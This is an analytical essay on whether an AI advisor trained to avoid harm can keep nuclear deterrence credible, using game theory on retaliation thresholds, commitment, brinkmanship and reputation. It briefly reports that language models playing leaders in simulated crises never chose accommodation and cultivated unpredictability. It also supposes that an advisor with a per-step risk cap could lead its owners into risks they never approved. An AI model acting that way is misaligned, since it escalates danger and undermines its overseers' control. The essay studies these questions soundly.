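# Can an AI strategic advisor make deterrence credible and still reliably avoid escalation?

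## The conflict between deterring and not escalating, in one small game

Deterrence means persuading an opponent not to act by making the expected losses from acting exceed the gain. States do this with armies, alliances and, since 1945, nuclear weapons. Quackenbush (2010) writes in *Deterrence theory* that a would-be attacker has to believe that the state has an effective military, that it could impose unacceptable losses, and that it would carry out its threat after an attack. The last belief is the hardest to create because retaliation usually hurts the side that retaliates, and attackers know this.

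Nuclear-armed states are rapidly integrating AI into their nuclear weapons operations, according to the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026). Suppose one such system advises leaders in a crisis, and its developers have trained it to avoid harm. The leaders want an advisor that will not talk them into a war, but they also want an opponent to keep believing that an attack would bring a response. These goals may conflict if the opponent learns that the advisor never recommends responding.

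### Terms

The economist Thomas Schelling, in *The Art of Commitment* (1966), separated deterrence from compellence, which means using threats to make an opponent stop or undo something already begun. In his example, a driver who parks across a road can sit there and leave the other driver to decide whether to collide. Someone who wants the parked car gone has to build up so much speed that only the parked driver can prevent the crash. Compellence also needs a deadline, whereas a deterrent threat can stand indefinitely. A cautious advisor therefore has less difficulty with deterrence than with compellence, which usually requires somebody to recommend the first move.

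Credibility is the degree to which an opponent believes that a threat or promise would be carried out. Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which a chemist walks safely past the London police because they believe he would blow himself up along with anyone who tried to arrest him. It doesn't matter whether he really would. Zagare's *Perfect Deterrence Theory* uses the word more narrowly, for threats that would be rational to carry out. The wider sense is more useful for thinking about AI, because an opponent can believe a threat that a machine would not carry out, or doubt one that it would.

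An escalation ladder is an ordered list of actions in a crisis, from protest to all-out war. The American strategist Herman Kahn drew the best-known one, with 44 rungs, in *On Escalation* (1965). According to a review in The Harvard Crimson (1965), it begins with an "ostensible crisis", in which neither side takes the other's demands seriously, and ends with "spasm war", in which a nation fires its whole arsenal. Nuclear weapons are first used at rung 15, and the historian Lawrence Freedman, writing in the magazine Prospect, counts almost thirty distinct ways of using them after that. Georgetown Security Studies Review (2022) points out that Kahn offered the ladder as an aid to thought and warned against treating it as a rigid template for every crisis. Leaders face a fresh decision at each rung, so developers could give an AI advisor a response ceiling, a written rule that caps how far up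 the ladder it may recommend going.

An AI could be an advisor, which recommends while a human decides; a delegate, which decides on someone's behalf; or an automatic launcher, which executes a fixed rule with no further choice, much as a minefield does. *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* (Lonergan, 2025) groups recommendations and delegated decisions together as decision support. But an opponent facing an advisor has to guess how a leader will treat the advice, while with a delegate, only the machine's choice is uncertain.

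The Soviet Perimeter system was nearly automatic. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* reports that, by most accounts, Perimeter would detect a nuclear attack, notify the General Staff and check for a response. If none came, it would transfer launch authority to local commanders and fire communication rockets carrying the order. Experts still disagree about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it.

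### The game

A challenger decides whether to attack. If it does, a defender decides whether to concede or retaliate. Peace has a payoff of zero for both sides, and both know all the payoffs.

| Outcome | Challenger | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, defender concedes | +4 | −6 |
| Attack, defender retaliates | −6 | −10 |

Game theorists solve a game like this by backward induction, working out the last move first and then using it to work out the move before. The defender moves last, after the attack has happened. Conceding would lose it 6 and retaliating would lose it 10, so it concedes. The challenger can predict this, so it attacks, because attacking gives it 4 and not attacking gives it 0. The defender ends up with −6, though it would have had 0 if the challenger had expected retaliation.

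In another pair of plans, the defender intends to retaliate, the challenger believes it, and no attack comes. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, because neither side could gain by changing only its own plan. But the defender would abandon its plan if an attack came. Quackenbush explains that only "attack, then concede" is subgame perfect, a stricter test that requires every planned move to be the best one available when it has to be made. In *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (1968), a lecture first given in 1959, Ellsberg said that a threat has a certain built-in implausibility because carrying it out would leave the threatener worse off.

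The game does not involve an AI yet. A human government defending with these payoffs has the same problem, because it loses 10 by retaliating and only 6 by conceding. If the defender lost only 5 by retaliating, it would rather retaliate than concede, and the challenger would foresee this and not challenge. Most of the classical devices for making threats believable, including brinkmanship (raising a shared risk of disaster that neither side fully controls), are attempts to work around that difference in losses.

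People in laboratories do not reliably play by backward induction either. In *Credible Threats*, Dufwenberg, Li and Smith (2025) ran games with the same structure for money. In one version, the first player can either share, which gives them $7 and the second player $13, or grab. After a grab, the second player can accept $3 while the first gets $17, or punish, which leaves both with nothing. If both players care only about money, the first should grab and the second should accept. But when second players could send messages, their threats changed expectations, made costly punishment more common, and deterred first players.

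Dufwenberg and colleagues propose anger as the explanation. They define frustration as the gap between what a player expected and the best the player can still get. In their model, someone who expected $13 and can now get at most $3 has a frustration of $10, and will punish if their sensitivity to frustration exceeds 3/(10 × 17), or about 0.02. A threat makes punishment more likely because it raises what the threatener expects to receive. It is hard to say how far this applies to governments with nuclear weapons, but it does suggest that some of the credibility of human threats comes from anger, which an advisor trained to be calm and to minimise harm may not supply.

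### The retaliation threshold

The defender does not have to make retaliation certain. Let *p* be the probability that the challenger assigns to it. Attacking is then worth, on average,

4(1 − *p*) − 6*p* = 4 − 10*p*

and staying at home is worth 0. The two are equal when *p* = 4/(4 + 6) = 0.4. Below 0.4 the challenger attacks, and above it the challenger prefers not to. This is the retaliation threshold: the lowest perceived probability of retaliation at which an opponent prefers not to attack. In general it equals the gain from an unpunished attack divided by the sum of that gain and the loss from a punished one. Later sections reuse these numbers.

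The threshold rises to 8/14, about 0.57, if the prize doubles to 8, and falls to 0.1 if the punishment grows from 6 to 36. Some nuclear strategists relied heavily on the second effect, arguing that the mere possibility of nuclear retaliation is enough to deter.

The formula does not include the defender's own loss of 10. Schelling called this a paradox of deterrence. How badly carrying out a threat would hurt the side making it need not make a critical difference, provided the opponent believes the threat. The loss matters because it gives the opponent the best reason to doubt that the defender would carry out the threat.

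Retaliating only some of the time can also be worse for the defender than never retaliating. If the defender would retaliate 30% of the time and the challenger knows this, attacking is still worth 1 to the challenger, so it attacks. The defender then loses 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 10 = 7.2 on average, compared with 6 if it always conceded.

Even if both sides can do the backward induction, a probability like *p* can arise because the challenger does not know what kind of defender it faces. Zagare and Kilgour (2009), in *Rudimentary Asymmetric Deterrence Game*, analyse a version in which the defender may be Hard, preferring a fight to a concession, or Soft, with the opposite preference. With the payoffs above, the challenger is deterred if it believes the chance of facing a Hard defender is above 0.4. An AI advisor that is publicly known to be gentle gives the challenger evidence that the defender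 is Soft.

The "critical risk" in Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) is a precursor of this threshold. It is the probability that the Soviet Union would have to assign to an American first strike for striking first to look as good as waiting. The calculation is similar, but expecting a first strike gives a state more reason to attack, whereas expecting retaliation deters it. A defender therefore wants its opponent to think retaliation likely and an unprovoked attack very unlikely.

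Zagare adds a third move to the two-move game, in which the challenger, having met resistance, either holds firm or backs down. If war is the worst outcome for both sides, the challenger will back down. The defender can therefore resist without causing a war, and the challenger, foreseeing a humiliation, never issues the challenge. Deterrence works there even though neither side is willing to fight, so an advisor that would recommend resisting but never fighting might do perfectly well. In the two-move game, resisting and fighting are the same act, so it tests a peaceable advisor more harshly than some real crises would.

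### What "non-escalatory" can mean

A general and an AI developer could both ask for a non-escalatory advisor and want different things. "Non-escalatory" has at least four meanings, and they don't all imply the same choice at the defender's move.

Reliably avoiding escalation might mean never recommending force. The advisor would then recommend conceding after every attack. If the challenger knows this and expects the leaders to follow the advice, *p* is 0, the challenger attacks, and deterrence fails. Kahn made much the same point about people, arguing that a side desperate to settle without any risk of harm is "likely to get a very bad bargain", a line quoted in The New York Review of Books.

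Never striking first is a far weaker demand, and in this game it doesn't weaken deterrence. The defender always moves second, so an advisor can follow the rule and still recommend retaliation every time. The rule probably helps deterrence, because a threat works only alongside an assurance that an opponent who holds back will be left alone. Schelling noted that an enemy who expects an attack anyway has more reason to strike, and to do it quickly.

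Then there is never going above the opponent's last step. The game has no rungs, so the answer depends on what a reply at the same level would do to the challenger:

- If the reply still leaves the challenger at −6, the advisor can recommend it and the threshold stays at 0.4.
- If it leaves the challenger at −2, the threshold rises to 4/(4 + 2), about 0.67, and the threat has to be more believable to work.
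- If it leaves the challenger with 1 of its original 4, nothing works. Even certain retaliation is then better for the challenger than staying at home. Zagare would say that the threat lacks capability, since it does not hurt enough.

So a matching rule conflicts with deterrence only when the matching reply is too weak to cancel the gain. In practice, the two sides would also have to agree on which rung an action belongs on, and they may well disagree.

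The last meaning, leaving the crisis less dangerous than before, sounds the most sensible but is the most ambiguous, because its effect on deterrence depends on whether the advisor applies it to each move or to a whole policy. Suppose we measure danger roughly by the two sides' combined losses. After an attack, conceding leaves them 2 worse off in total, and retaliating leaves them 16 worse off. An advisor that picks the less dangerous option at each move will concede, and an opponent that understands this will attack. An advisor that compares whole policies in advance will choose retaliation if the opponent will believe it, because then there is no attack and nobody loses anything. If developers train a model by scoring its answers one situation at a time, it seems more likely to learn the move-by-move reasoning, though only testing could settle that.

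### What "reliably" adds

One test in which an advisor avoids escalation says little about whether it is reliable. A reliable advisor would also avoid escalation when the question is reworded, when it is asked a hundred times, and under pressure such as a deadline or a report of heavy casualties. Models from 2024 struggled to be consistent even without such pressure. *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations* (2024) found that all five models tested gave answers that differed in substance, well beyond differences in wording or sentence structure. GPT-4 was the least consistent, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini were the most. Consistency improved when the question concerned a specific incident, probably because fewer responses were reasonable. But consistency doesn't guarantee restraint. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026),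 three newer models playing leaders in a nuclear crisis never chose accommodation or withdrawal.

An advisor that usually concedes but occasionally retaliates is a poor deterrent. Suppose it recommends conceding 95% of the time and retaliating the other 5%, and its leaders always follow its advice. A 5% chance of retaliation is far below the threshold for deterrence, so a challenger that knows the odds attacks anyway, and one attack in twenty ends in the outcome that is worst for both sides.

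A deterring advisor has to be reliable in two situations: it must recommend retaliation after an attack and hold back when there has been none. These requirements don't conflict logically, because they apply to different branches of the game, but evidence that an advisor meets the first is hard to get. Schelling observed in *The Diplomacy of Violence* that successful threats are the ones nobody has to carry out. An advisor that deters well will therefore build up a long record of restraint in peacetime but no record of what it recommends after an attack. Its owners and opponents both have to rely on simulations to predict what it would recommend then.

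### What the advisor would do, and what the opponent believes

The analysis so far depends on *p*, the probability the challenger assigns to retaliation. The actual probability that the defender would retaliate is a separate number, *r*. The challenger decides whether to attack based on *p*, and what happens after an attack depends on *r*. If *p* is 0.5, the challenger stays put even if the defender would never retaliate. If *p* is 0.2, the challenger attacks, and a defender certain to retaliate ends up at war. Schelling had this second case in mind when he wrote of an intention to fight that "if it is true, saying so does not always make it believed".

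Training an advisor to avoid harm changes *r*, to the extent that leaders follow its advice. It changes *p* only if the opponent finds out about the training. Lonergan argues that, in general, whether a deterrent threat works depends on how the adversary perceives it, and adds that the opacity of AI models makes capability and intent harder to judge. That opacity can protect a gentle advisor's owners, since an opponent that knows nothing of the advisor has no new reason to attack. For the same reason, a firm advisor adds nothing to deterrence while it stays secret.

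Restraint becomes dangerous when the opponent knows about it and can count on it. The opponent might read about it in a published rule, or get a copy of the model and test it on the same crisis a thousand times. The more the opponent learns, the closer *p* moves to *r*. If training has pushed *r* close to zero, *p* ends up well below 0.4.

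## How threats become believable: binding commitments and shared risk

The defender in the two-move game can try to make its threat believable in two ways. It can change its own payoffs before an attack, so that retaliating becomes better than conceding, or it can threaten something less than certain war, such as a small chance of one. Strategists worked out both methods in the 1950s and 1960s, and neither is easy to combine with a cautious advisor.

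### Giving up a choice

In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that a bargainer can gain by giving up freedom of choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer. The seller knows this, so he won't believe the buyer's claim that he will pay only $16,000. But suppose the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000, more than the house is worth to him. His claim is now true, and the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

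The game of chicken has the same logic. Two drivers speed towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. The table below shows the game as a crisis, with the challenger's payoff first in each cell. The prize is still worth 4 to the challenger, and the defender still loses 6 by conceding it, but a collision is now a nuclear war in which each side loses 96.

| | Defender backs down | Defender stands firm |
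|---|---|---|
| Challenger backs down | +1, −2 | 0, 0 |
| Challenger stands firm | +4, −6 | −96, −96 |

If both sides back down, they settle on a compromise that gives the challenger a little. Each side wants to stand firm if it expects the other to back down, and to back down if it expects the other to stand firm. There are therefore two Nash equilibria in which neither side randomizes, each favoring a different side, and the payoffs alone don't determine which one they will reach. In a game of chicken, a driver can settle it by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver can see. The other driver must then choose between backing down, with a payoff of 0, and standing firm, with a payoff of −96. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) applies this old image to automated nuclear launch (covered in a later section).

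Schelling advised leaving the opponent the "last clear chance" to avoid a collision, a phrase he took from accident law. To deter an attack he expected, the Greek commander Xenophon placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine, so that the enemy could see they would have to fight. Chiang Kai-shek similarly moved many of his best troops to the island of Quemoy, where they could hardly have evacuated under fire and the United States would probably have had to help them.

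The method can go wrong in several ways. If the other driver doesn't see the wheel go, the first driver has only lost the ability to swerve. Both drivers may throw out their wheels at once. People can also sometimes undo a commitment. The seller of the house, for example, could find the third party and offer a modest sum to cancel the bet. Once a threat has failed to deter, both sides want to undo the commitment behind it, though they may not manage to. With nuclear weapons, the temptation to undo it would be enormous. Schelling expected the Soviet Union to suspect that the Americans would think again and find a way to give it what his children called "one more chance".

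An AI advisor could make it more reasonable to suspect that leaders still have a way out of a commitment. Schelling thought that deterrence usually fails because someone sees an option that the defender forgot to close off. Finding overlooked options is a large part of what leaders want from an advisor. This helps in most crises, but it weakens any commitment that depends on leaders having no way out.

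### Threats and warnings

A declaration doesn't need a commitment behind it if the speaker would have reason to carry it out anyway. Schelling suggested calling this a "warning" and kept the word "threat" for a declaration that one will do something one would rather not do when the time comes. A householder who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, while one who says he will shoot is making a threat. *Coercive Cooperation*, an essay on rivalry between great powers with advanced AI, classes a promise to defend the homeland as a warning and a promise to answer an attack on an ally with a nuclear strike as a threat.

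In the two-move game, "we will retaliate" is a threat, because the defender would rather lose 6 by not retaliating than lose 10 by retaliating. If it preferred to retaliate, the same words would be a warning, and it would only have to convince the challenger of that preference. That can still be difficult, but Schelling observed that it is easier to prove something true than something false. An honest advisor could help by documenting what its leaders would want after an attack in a form that outsiders can check.

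A successful commitment turns a threat into a warning. After the buyer has made his bet, he can describe his incentives truthfully and still get the low price. So an AI that refuses to bluff doesn't have to undermine its leaders' threats, as long as the leaders have actually changed their incentives first. But the AI also has to care about those new incentives, which is less certain than it looks.

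### Tying hands and sinking costs

*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguishes two kinds of costly signal. Leaders tie their hands when they do something that will hurt them only if they fail to follow through, such as making a public promise that voters will punish them for breaking. They sink costs when they do something expensive in advance, such as mobilising troops, and bear the expense whether or not they follow through.

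Suppose the defender in the two-move game publicly promises to retaliate, and its leaders would lose a further 5 by breaking that promise. They would now lose 11 by conceding and still lose 10 by retaliating, so they would retaliate. If the challenger understands this, it stays at home and the defender loses nothing.

Now suppose the defender spends the 5 on mobilisation instead, and the troops make no difference to the fighting. It loses 11 in total if it concedes and 15 if it retaliates. The gap is still 4, so it would concede anyway. Sunk costs can make a threat credible only by revealing what the defender already prefers. Imagine a second defender, which would lose 12 by conceding and would therefore rather fight and lose 10. It would spend up to 10 to keep the challenger away, while the original defender would never spend more than 6, because it would lose only 6 by conceding. A challenger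 that sees a mobilisation costing 7 can therefore infer that it faces the second defender. If the challenger then stays away, that defender loses 7 rather than the 10 it would lose in a fight.

Fearon found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands, even though this makes war more likely. In the example, the defender loses nothing by making a promise that works, whereas it spends the money for a mobilisation either way. But the promise also commits a defender that would have conceded to fight, so if the challenger misreads it and attacks, the result is a war that would not otherwise have happened. Sunk costs leave the defender as free to back down as before.

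In the equilibria of Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either kind of signal. He listed this as a puzzle, because the reasoning that rules out bluffing does not seem to apply in every real crisis.

Slantchev, a political scientist, argues that real military moves sink costs and tie hands at once. Keeping troops at a border costs money from the first day. If the troops also improve the defender's chances in a fight, they make fighting more attractive relative to conceding, which can commit a government without any public promise.

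All this assumes that whoever decides will feel the costs. A president who has promised to retaliate may do so to avoid disgrace. If an AI advisor scores its options by the number of deaths, the promise will not change its advice, because the score does not include disgrace. Better military odds might change the advice if they meant fewer deaths. Developers who want an advisor to support its leaders' commitments would have to decide how much a broken promise should weigh against lives, which most would probably find uncomfortable.

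### Do audiences tie leaders' hands?

Political scientists use the term "audience cost" for the political damage leaders suffer when they back down from a threat. Fearon introduced the term in 1994 and suggested that backing down hurts democratic leaders more than dictators, which would make democracies' threats more credible.

The statistical evidence partly supports this. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War* fits a model to monthly records of international disputes from 1993 to 2007, counting country A facing country B separately from B facing A. In 78% of these pairs, audience costs encourage a country to stand firm and push its opponent to back down, as the theory predicts. But in 81%, raising a country's audience costs also encourages it to start disputes. This makes sense because a government that expects others to believe its threats has more reason to make them. A device for strengthening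 deterrence can therefore also encourage aggression.

Researchers cannot observe audience costs directly, though, so the study infers them from what states did, using a model in which leaders respond to such costs. The 78% is therefore not a count of leaders who kept their word because they feared voters.

Reiter (2025), in *Introduction*, the first chapter of a book on tied hands, doubts that governments make many binding commitments. He argues that leaders dislike tying their hands because they want to be able to stay out of the wrong war. He says every alliance since 1945 contains flexible language that lets members stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. He also finds no clear violations of those treaties, though such flexible treaties are hard to violate. Lyndon Johnson did believe in 1964 that an alliance obliged him to defend South Vietnam, but Reiter treats him as an exception.

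Reiter thinks states prefer to sink costs, but in Fearon's model, they do better on average by tying their hands. Both can be true if leaders care more about avoiding a catastrophic war than about doing well on average. Reiter thinks governments avoid some hand-tying devices precisely because those devices would work. If he is right, a cautious AI advisor that recommended against binding commitments would be giving most leaders advice they already follow.

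### Brinkmanship, step by step

Audience costs are also too small to make the largest threats credible. In the chicken game, the defender loses 6 by conceding and 96 by going to war, so it would choose war only if the political penalty for conceding exceeded 90.

The same enormous cost makes a much smaller threat sufficient, because it lowers the retaliation threshold from 40% to 4/(4 + 96), or 4%. A small risk of war can therefore do the work of a certain one. Schelling called this the threat that leaves something to chance, and it is the basis of brinkmanship. A single round might go like this:

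1. The challenger seizes the prize.
2. The defender takes a step that creates a 5% chance of war, perhaps by sending ships into close contact with the challenger's. It offers to withdraw them if the challenger gives way.
3. The challenger works out what holding on is worth: 0.95 × 4 − 0.05 × 96 = −1. Giving way is worth 0, so it gives way.
4. If it holds on anyway, both sides run the 5% risk. If there is no war, the defender has to raise the risk again or concede.

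The defender has a calculation to make before step 2. If the challenger gives way, the defender loses nothing. If the challenger holds on and the defender then concedes, the defender's average payoff is 0.95 × (−6) − 0.05 × 96 = −10.5. Let *y* be the probability that the challenger gives way. Running the risk beats conceding at once only if

10.5(1 − *y*) < 6

which requires *y* to be above about 43%. So a defender may refuse to run a risk that is large enough to deter, simply because it isn't confident enough that the challenger will see sense.

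The danger has to be at least partly outside the defender's control. If the defender's leaders could always stop short of war, the challenger would expect them to. *Conflicts that Leave Something to Chance* (Schram, 2025) lists some ways a conventional fight could go nuclear by accident. An early-warning system may give a false alarm, soldiers may misread a map or go further than their leaders wanted, and attacks on communications may convince a government that it is about to lose its ability to retaliate.

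Crises usually last longer than one round. *Brinkmanship and Nuclear Deterrence* (Nalebuff, 1986) models them as a war of attrition, in which both sides endure the danger until one gives up. The total risk each side will tolerate matters most in such a contest. If every hour becomes twice as dangerous, a side that will tolerate a total risk of 4% leaves in roughly half the time. In Robert Powell's *Nuclear Deterrence Theory* (1990), the two sides bid against each other by raising the risk, and a side's resolve is the greatest risk it would run to prevail. In this example the challenger's resolve is 4% and the defender's is 6/96, or 6.25%, the risk at which the expected loss from war equals the loss from conceding.

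### Why uncertainty is essential

If both sides knew these limits, nobody would run any risk. The challenger would see that the defender can bear a 6.25% risk while it can bear only 4%, and it would not attack. If the prize were worth 8, the challenger's limit would be 8/104, about 7.7%, and the defender, knowing it would lose, would concede immediately. In lecture notes on crisis signalling, Slantchev (2014) makes the general point that the subgame perfect equilibria of the escalation game never include war when both sides have complete information.

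Now suppose the defender doesn't know whether the prize is worth 4 or 8 to the challenger. A challenger that values it at 4 will give way to a 5% risk of war, and one that values it at 8 will not. If the defender thinks there is a 60% chance that the value is 4, its expected loss from running the risk is 0.4 × 10.5 = 4.2, so it runs the risk. The overall chance of war is then 0.4 × 5%, or 2%. If the defender puts only a 40% chance on the lower value, its expected loss rises to 6.3 and it concedes, possibly to a challenger that would have backed down. Powell also concludes in his book that the more resolute side does not always win.

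Human character is one source of this uncertainty. Pauly and McDermott argue that chance becomes leverage because leaders differ in risk tolerance, emotional self-control and resilience. If leaders rely on an AI that their opponents can study, the opponents can more easily guess those leaders' limits.

This isn't always bad for them. An opponent that learned of a firm 10% limit would have less reason to test it than one that had to guess. Opponents are tempted to attack when the limit is both visible and low.

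### Armies change the calculation

In the simple model, conventional forces only create danger. Powell (2015), in *Nuclear Brinkmanship, Limited War, and Military Power*, added a trade-off between power and risk. Using more force may improve a side's chances on the battlefield, but it also makes nuclear escalation more likely. In his model, the challenger uses less force when the defender is more likely to have the greater resolve. A sharper trade-off makes very violent conflicts rarer and low-level conflicts more common, which strategists call the stability–instability paradox.

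Schram adds time. The longer two nuclear powers fight, the more chances there are for an accident, and evenly matched armies tend to fight for longer. If *w* is the defender's chance of winning a conventional war, his model makes the probability of a nuclear exchange

*n* / (*n* + *α*/(*w*(1 − *w*)))

where *n* is the rate at which accidents would end the war and *α* scales the rate at which one side would win it. Take *n* = 0.2 and *α* = 1 as an illustration. An even fight then has a 4.8% chance of going nuclear. A fight that the defender has a 90% chance of winning has only a 1.8% chance, because it would probably be over sooner.

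Nuclear risk makes war worse for the challenger, which helps deterrence, but it also makes war worse for the defender and may make it less willing to respond. The defender may then need a larger army than it would in a world without nuclear weapons. Schram also uses the model to explain why the Soviet Union crushed the Hungarian Revolution of 1956 so decisively, since a long campaign would have prolonged the nuclear risk.

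Two risk-averse AI advisors could recommend different operations and both reasonably count as non-escalatory. If the leaders have already decided to fight, an AI told to minimise the chance of nuclear war might recommend a larger and faster operation, while one told to minimise force might recommend a small one that drags on.

A state may also be able to coerce its opponent without relying on nuclear risk. *Threading the Needle* (2025) argues that a challenger can coerce a nuclear-armed opponent if it has a limited conventional option, meaning an operation that can succeed while staying below the level of escalation the challenger wants to avoid. A cautious advisor could recommend such an operation more easily than a threat that relies on nuclear risk, but many states will not have this option.

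### Has brinkmanship worked?

The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 is the standard example. *We haven't got but one more day* (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023) analyses it as a chicken game that unfolds over time, with both sides practising brinkmanship. In the usual account, the United States created a risk of accidental war and the Soviet Union gave way first.

Reiter rejects that account. He argues that the major Cold War crises, including Cuba, were much less dangerous than most people believe. On his reading of the archives, states almost never go to war by accident, and since 1945 they have never deliberately created that risk for advantage. He also argues that fear of accidental escalation has almost never made an opponent give in. *Standoffs*, a study of nuclear crisis bargaining, also concludes that nuclear weapons are poor tools of coercion, but its argument covers deliberate nuclear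 threats as well.

The absence of accidental wars is weaker evidence than it seems. Ten crises that each had a 2% chance of war would all pass peacefully about 82% of the time, so a peaceful record would be likely even if the danger were real. The documents showing what leaders intended are better evidence. They suggest that governments mostly avoid brinkmanship, but they can't show what would happen if a government seriously tried it.

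### Seeming mad

Leaders who are unwilling to create a real risk might pretend to be the kind of people who would. In the simple model, this "madman" strategy looks easy, because the challenger needs to believe only that there is a 4% chance that the defender would retaliate regardless of the consequences. Seeming mad can also protect a leader from other people's threats. Schelling recalled that Western diplomats struggled with Mohammad Mossadegh, the Iranian prime minister of the early 1950s, who reportedly wept and wore pyjamas. They could not tell whether he understood their threats.

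In 1959, Nikita Khrushchev told the American diplomat Averell Harriman that if the West sent tanks into Berlin, Soviet rockets would fly automatically. Khrushchev's colleagues around the table repeated the word "automatically". The French general Pierre Gallois admired this as shrewd deterrence. Schelling granted that such displays can have some effect, but he wanted the United States to buy something "a little less idiosyncratic" with the 50 billion dollars it was spending each year.

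Reiter finds that Mao, Khrushchev and Nixon all tried to feign madness and failed. Observers usually dismissed the act. Three cases can't rule the strategy out, but there is reason to expect more failures, because everyone knows what a leader has to gain by seeming mad.

Convincing a challenger that a leader is mad creates a different problem, because the challenger may then expect an attack even if it holds back. If *s* is the chance of war when the challenger holds back, it will do so only if the probability of retaliation exceeds 0.04 + 0.96*s*. If it thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader will start a war anyway, the threshold rises from 4% to 13.6%. A reputation for madness therefore helps only if it makes retaliation seem more likely without making an unprovoked attack seem almost as likely. The same arithmetic applies to some language models that have cultivated unpredictability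 when playing leaders in simulated crises, as a later section describes.

### An advisor with a limit on risk

An advisor that tolerates no risk of war will recommend conceding as soon as the defender's alternatives become at all dangerous. If the defender's leaders always follow this advice and the opponent knows it, the opponent can force a concession by making the crisis only slightly dangerous. The rule may also be impossible to follow literally, because conceding could carry some risk of war too.

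Developers might instead allow the advisor to take a small risk. The table shows what a single round of brinkmanship can achieve at different levels of risk, using the same costs as before. The middle column gives the most valuable prize a challenger would give up when facing that risk. The last column gives the minimum probability of the challenger giving way that would make the attempt worthwhile for the defender.

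| Risk of war | Largest prize the challenger would give up | Required chance that it gives way |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.97 | 13% |
| 2% | 1.96 | 23% |
| 5% | 5.05 | 43% |
| 10% | 10.67 | 60% |

With a 1% cap, the advisor can deter a challenger only if the prize is worth less than about 1, a quarter of its value in the example. That may be enough to deter border incidents and harassment at sea, but it won't deter an opponent that badly wants a piece of territory.

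The effect of the 1% cap depends on whether it applies to each recommendation or to the whole crisis. If it applies to each recommendation, the advisor can recommend five steps in a row that each carry a 1% risk, which add up to a 4.9% chance of war. A challenger that foresees all five would not attack for a prize of 4, but the advisor can lead its owners to a risk they never approved without breaking its instructions. If the cap applies to the whole crisis, the owners get the protection they probably had in mind, but the challenger learns exactly when the pressure will stop.

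Human governments have rarely been able to guarantee an opponent that the risk in a crisis will stay below a set limit. In October 1962, President Kennedy declared that any nuclear missile launched from Cuba would bring a full retaliatory response against the Soviet Union, although this was at odds with his own policy of proportionate replies. Schelling doubted that a more careful speech would have removed the danger, because even a responsible government finds it hard "to guarantee its own moderation in every circumstance". Nuclear threats have been credible partly because governments cannot give this guarantee. A published 1% cap on the risk over the whole crisis provides it, if the leaders keep to the cap. The challenger can then seize a prize worth 4, accept the 1% risk and expect a net gain of about 3.

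## How opponents exploit restraint they can count on

A challenger that can seize something at a known, small risk may well try again, and other states will notice. Leaders who rely on a cautious advisor therefore have to consider what the next opponent will learn from each concession. Game theorists found it surprisingly hard to justify the obvious remedy, which is to fight early to discourage everyone else.

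### The chain-store paradox

In 1978 the German economist Reinhard Selten described a chain store with branches in twenty towns. In each town in turn, a local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, and if it does, the chain either shares the market or starts a price war. The chain makes 5 in a town where nobody challenges it, 2 where it shares and 0 where it fights. It seems sensible for the chain to fight the first few rivals so that the rest stay away. If a reputation for fighting kept out the first seventeen rivals and the chain shared with the last three, it would make 91, compared with 40 if it shared in every town.

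By backward induction, the chain should share the market in every town. In the last town there are no later rivals to deter, so the chain shares, and the rival enters because it can foresee this. Nothing the chain does in the nineteenth town can change what happens in the twentieth, so it has no reason to fight in the nineteenth either. The same argument applies to every earlier town. Selten accepted the argument as valid but wrote that he would fight if he had to play.

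The two-move game has the same structure. If five challengers face the defender in turn, backward induction predicts five attacks and five concessions, and the defender loses 30. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) point out in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* that even a rival that had watched the chain fight in every previous town should still expect it to share the market in the next one. They trace this to the extreme assumption that everyone knows the chain's payoffs for certain, everyone knows that everyone knows them, and so on.

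### What a 1% doubt can do

Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, removed the challengers' certainty about the defender. In their model, the challengers think there is a small chance that the defender is Hard, meaning that it would rather fight than concede. They can all see how it responded to earlier attacks. A Hard defender always retaliates. A Soft one may also retaliate to pass for Hard, but a single concession permanently reveals that it is Soft.

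A Soft defender has no reason to bluff against the last challenger, because no later challenger remains to be deterred. The last challenger therefore stays away only if it believes the chance of a Hard defender is above 0.4, the retaliation threshold from the single game. A much smaller chance can deter the challenger before it, because a Soft defender might also fight. Suppose this earlier challenger believes the defender is Hard with probability *q*. In equilibrium, a Soft defender bluffs just often enough that a fight raises the last challenger's belief to exactly 0.4. By Bayes' rule, the total chance of retaliation is then *q*/0.4, which exceeds 0.4 when *q* is above 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. Each additional challenger multiplies the required probability by another 0.4.

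| Challengers left, including this one | Belief in a Hard defender needed to keep it away |
|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 4 | 2.6% |
| 3 | 6.4% |
| 2 | 16% |
| 1 | 40% |

Suppose all five challengers start out believing there is a 1.1% chance that the defender is Hard. The first does not attack, because it would face a 43% chance of retaliation. Without an attack, the second learns nothing about the defender, so its estimate is still 1.1%. It would take an estimate of 2.6% to deter it, so it attacks, with only a 17% chance of retaliation. If the defender retaliates, the remaining challengers raise their estimate to 6.4% and the third probably stays away. If the defender concedes, the other three attack freely.

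The doubt therefore spares a Soft defender one of five challenges, which reduces its expected loss from 30 to 24. It helps far more in a long series. With a hundred challengers and the same 1.1% doubt, the first 96 hold back.

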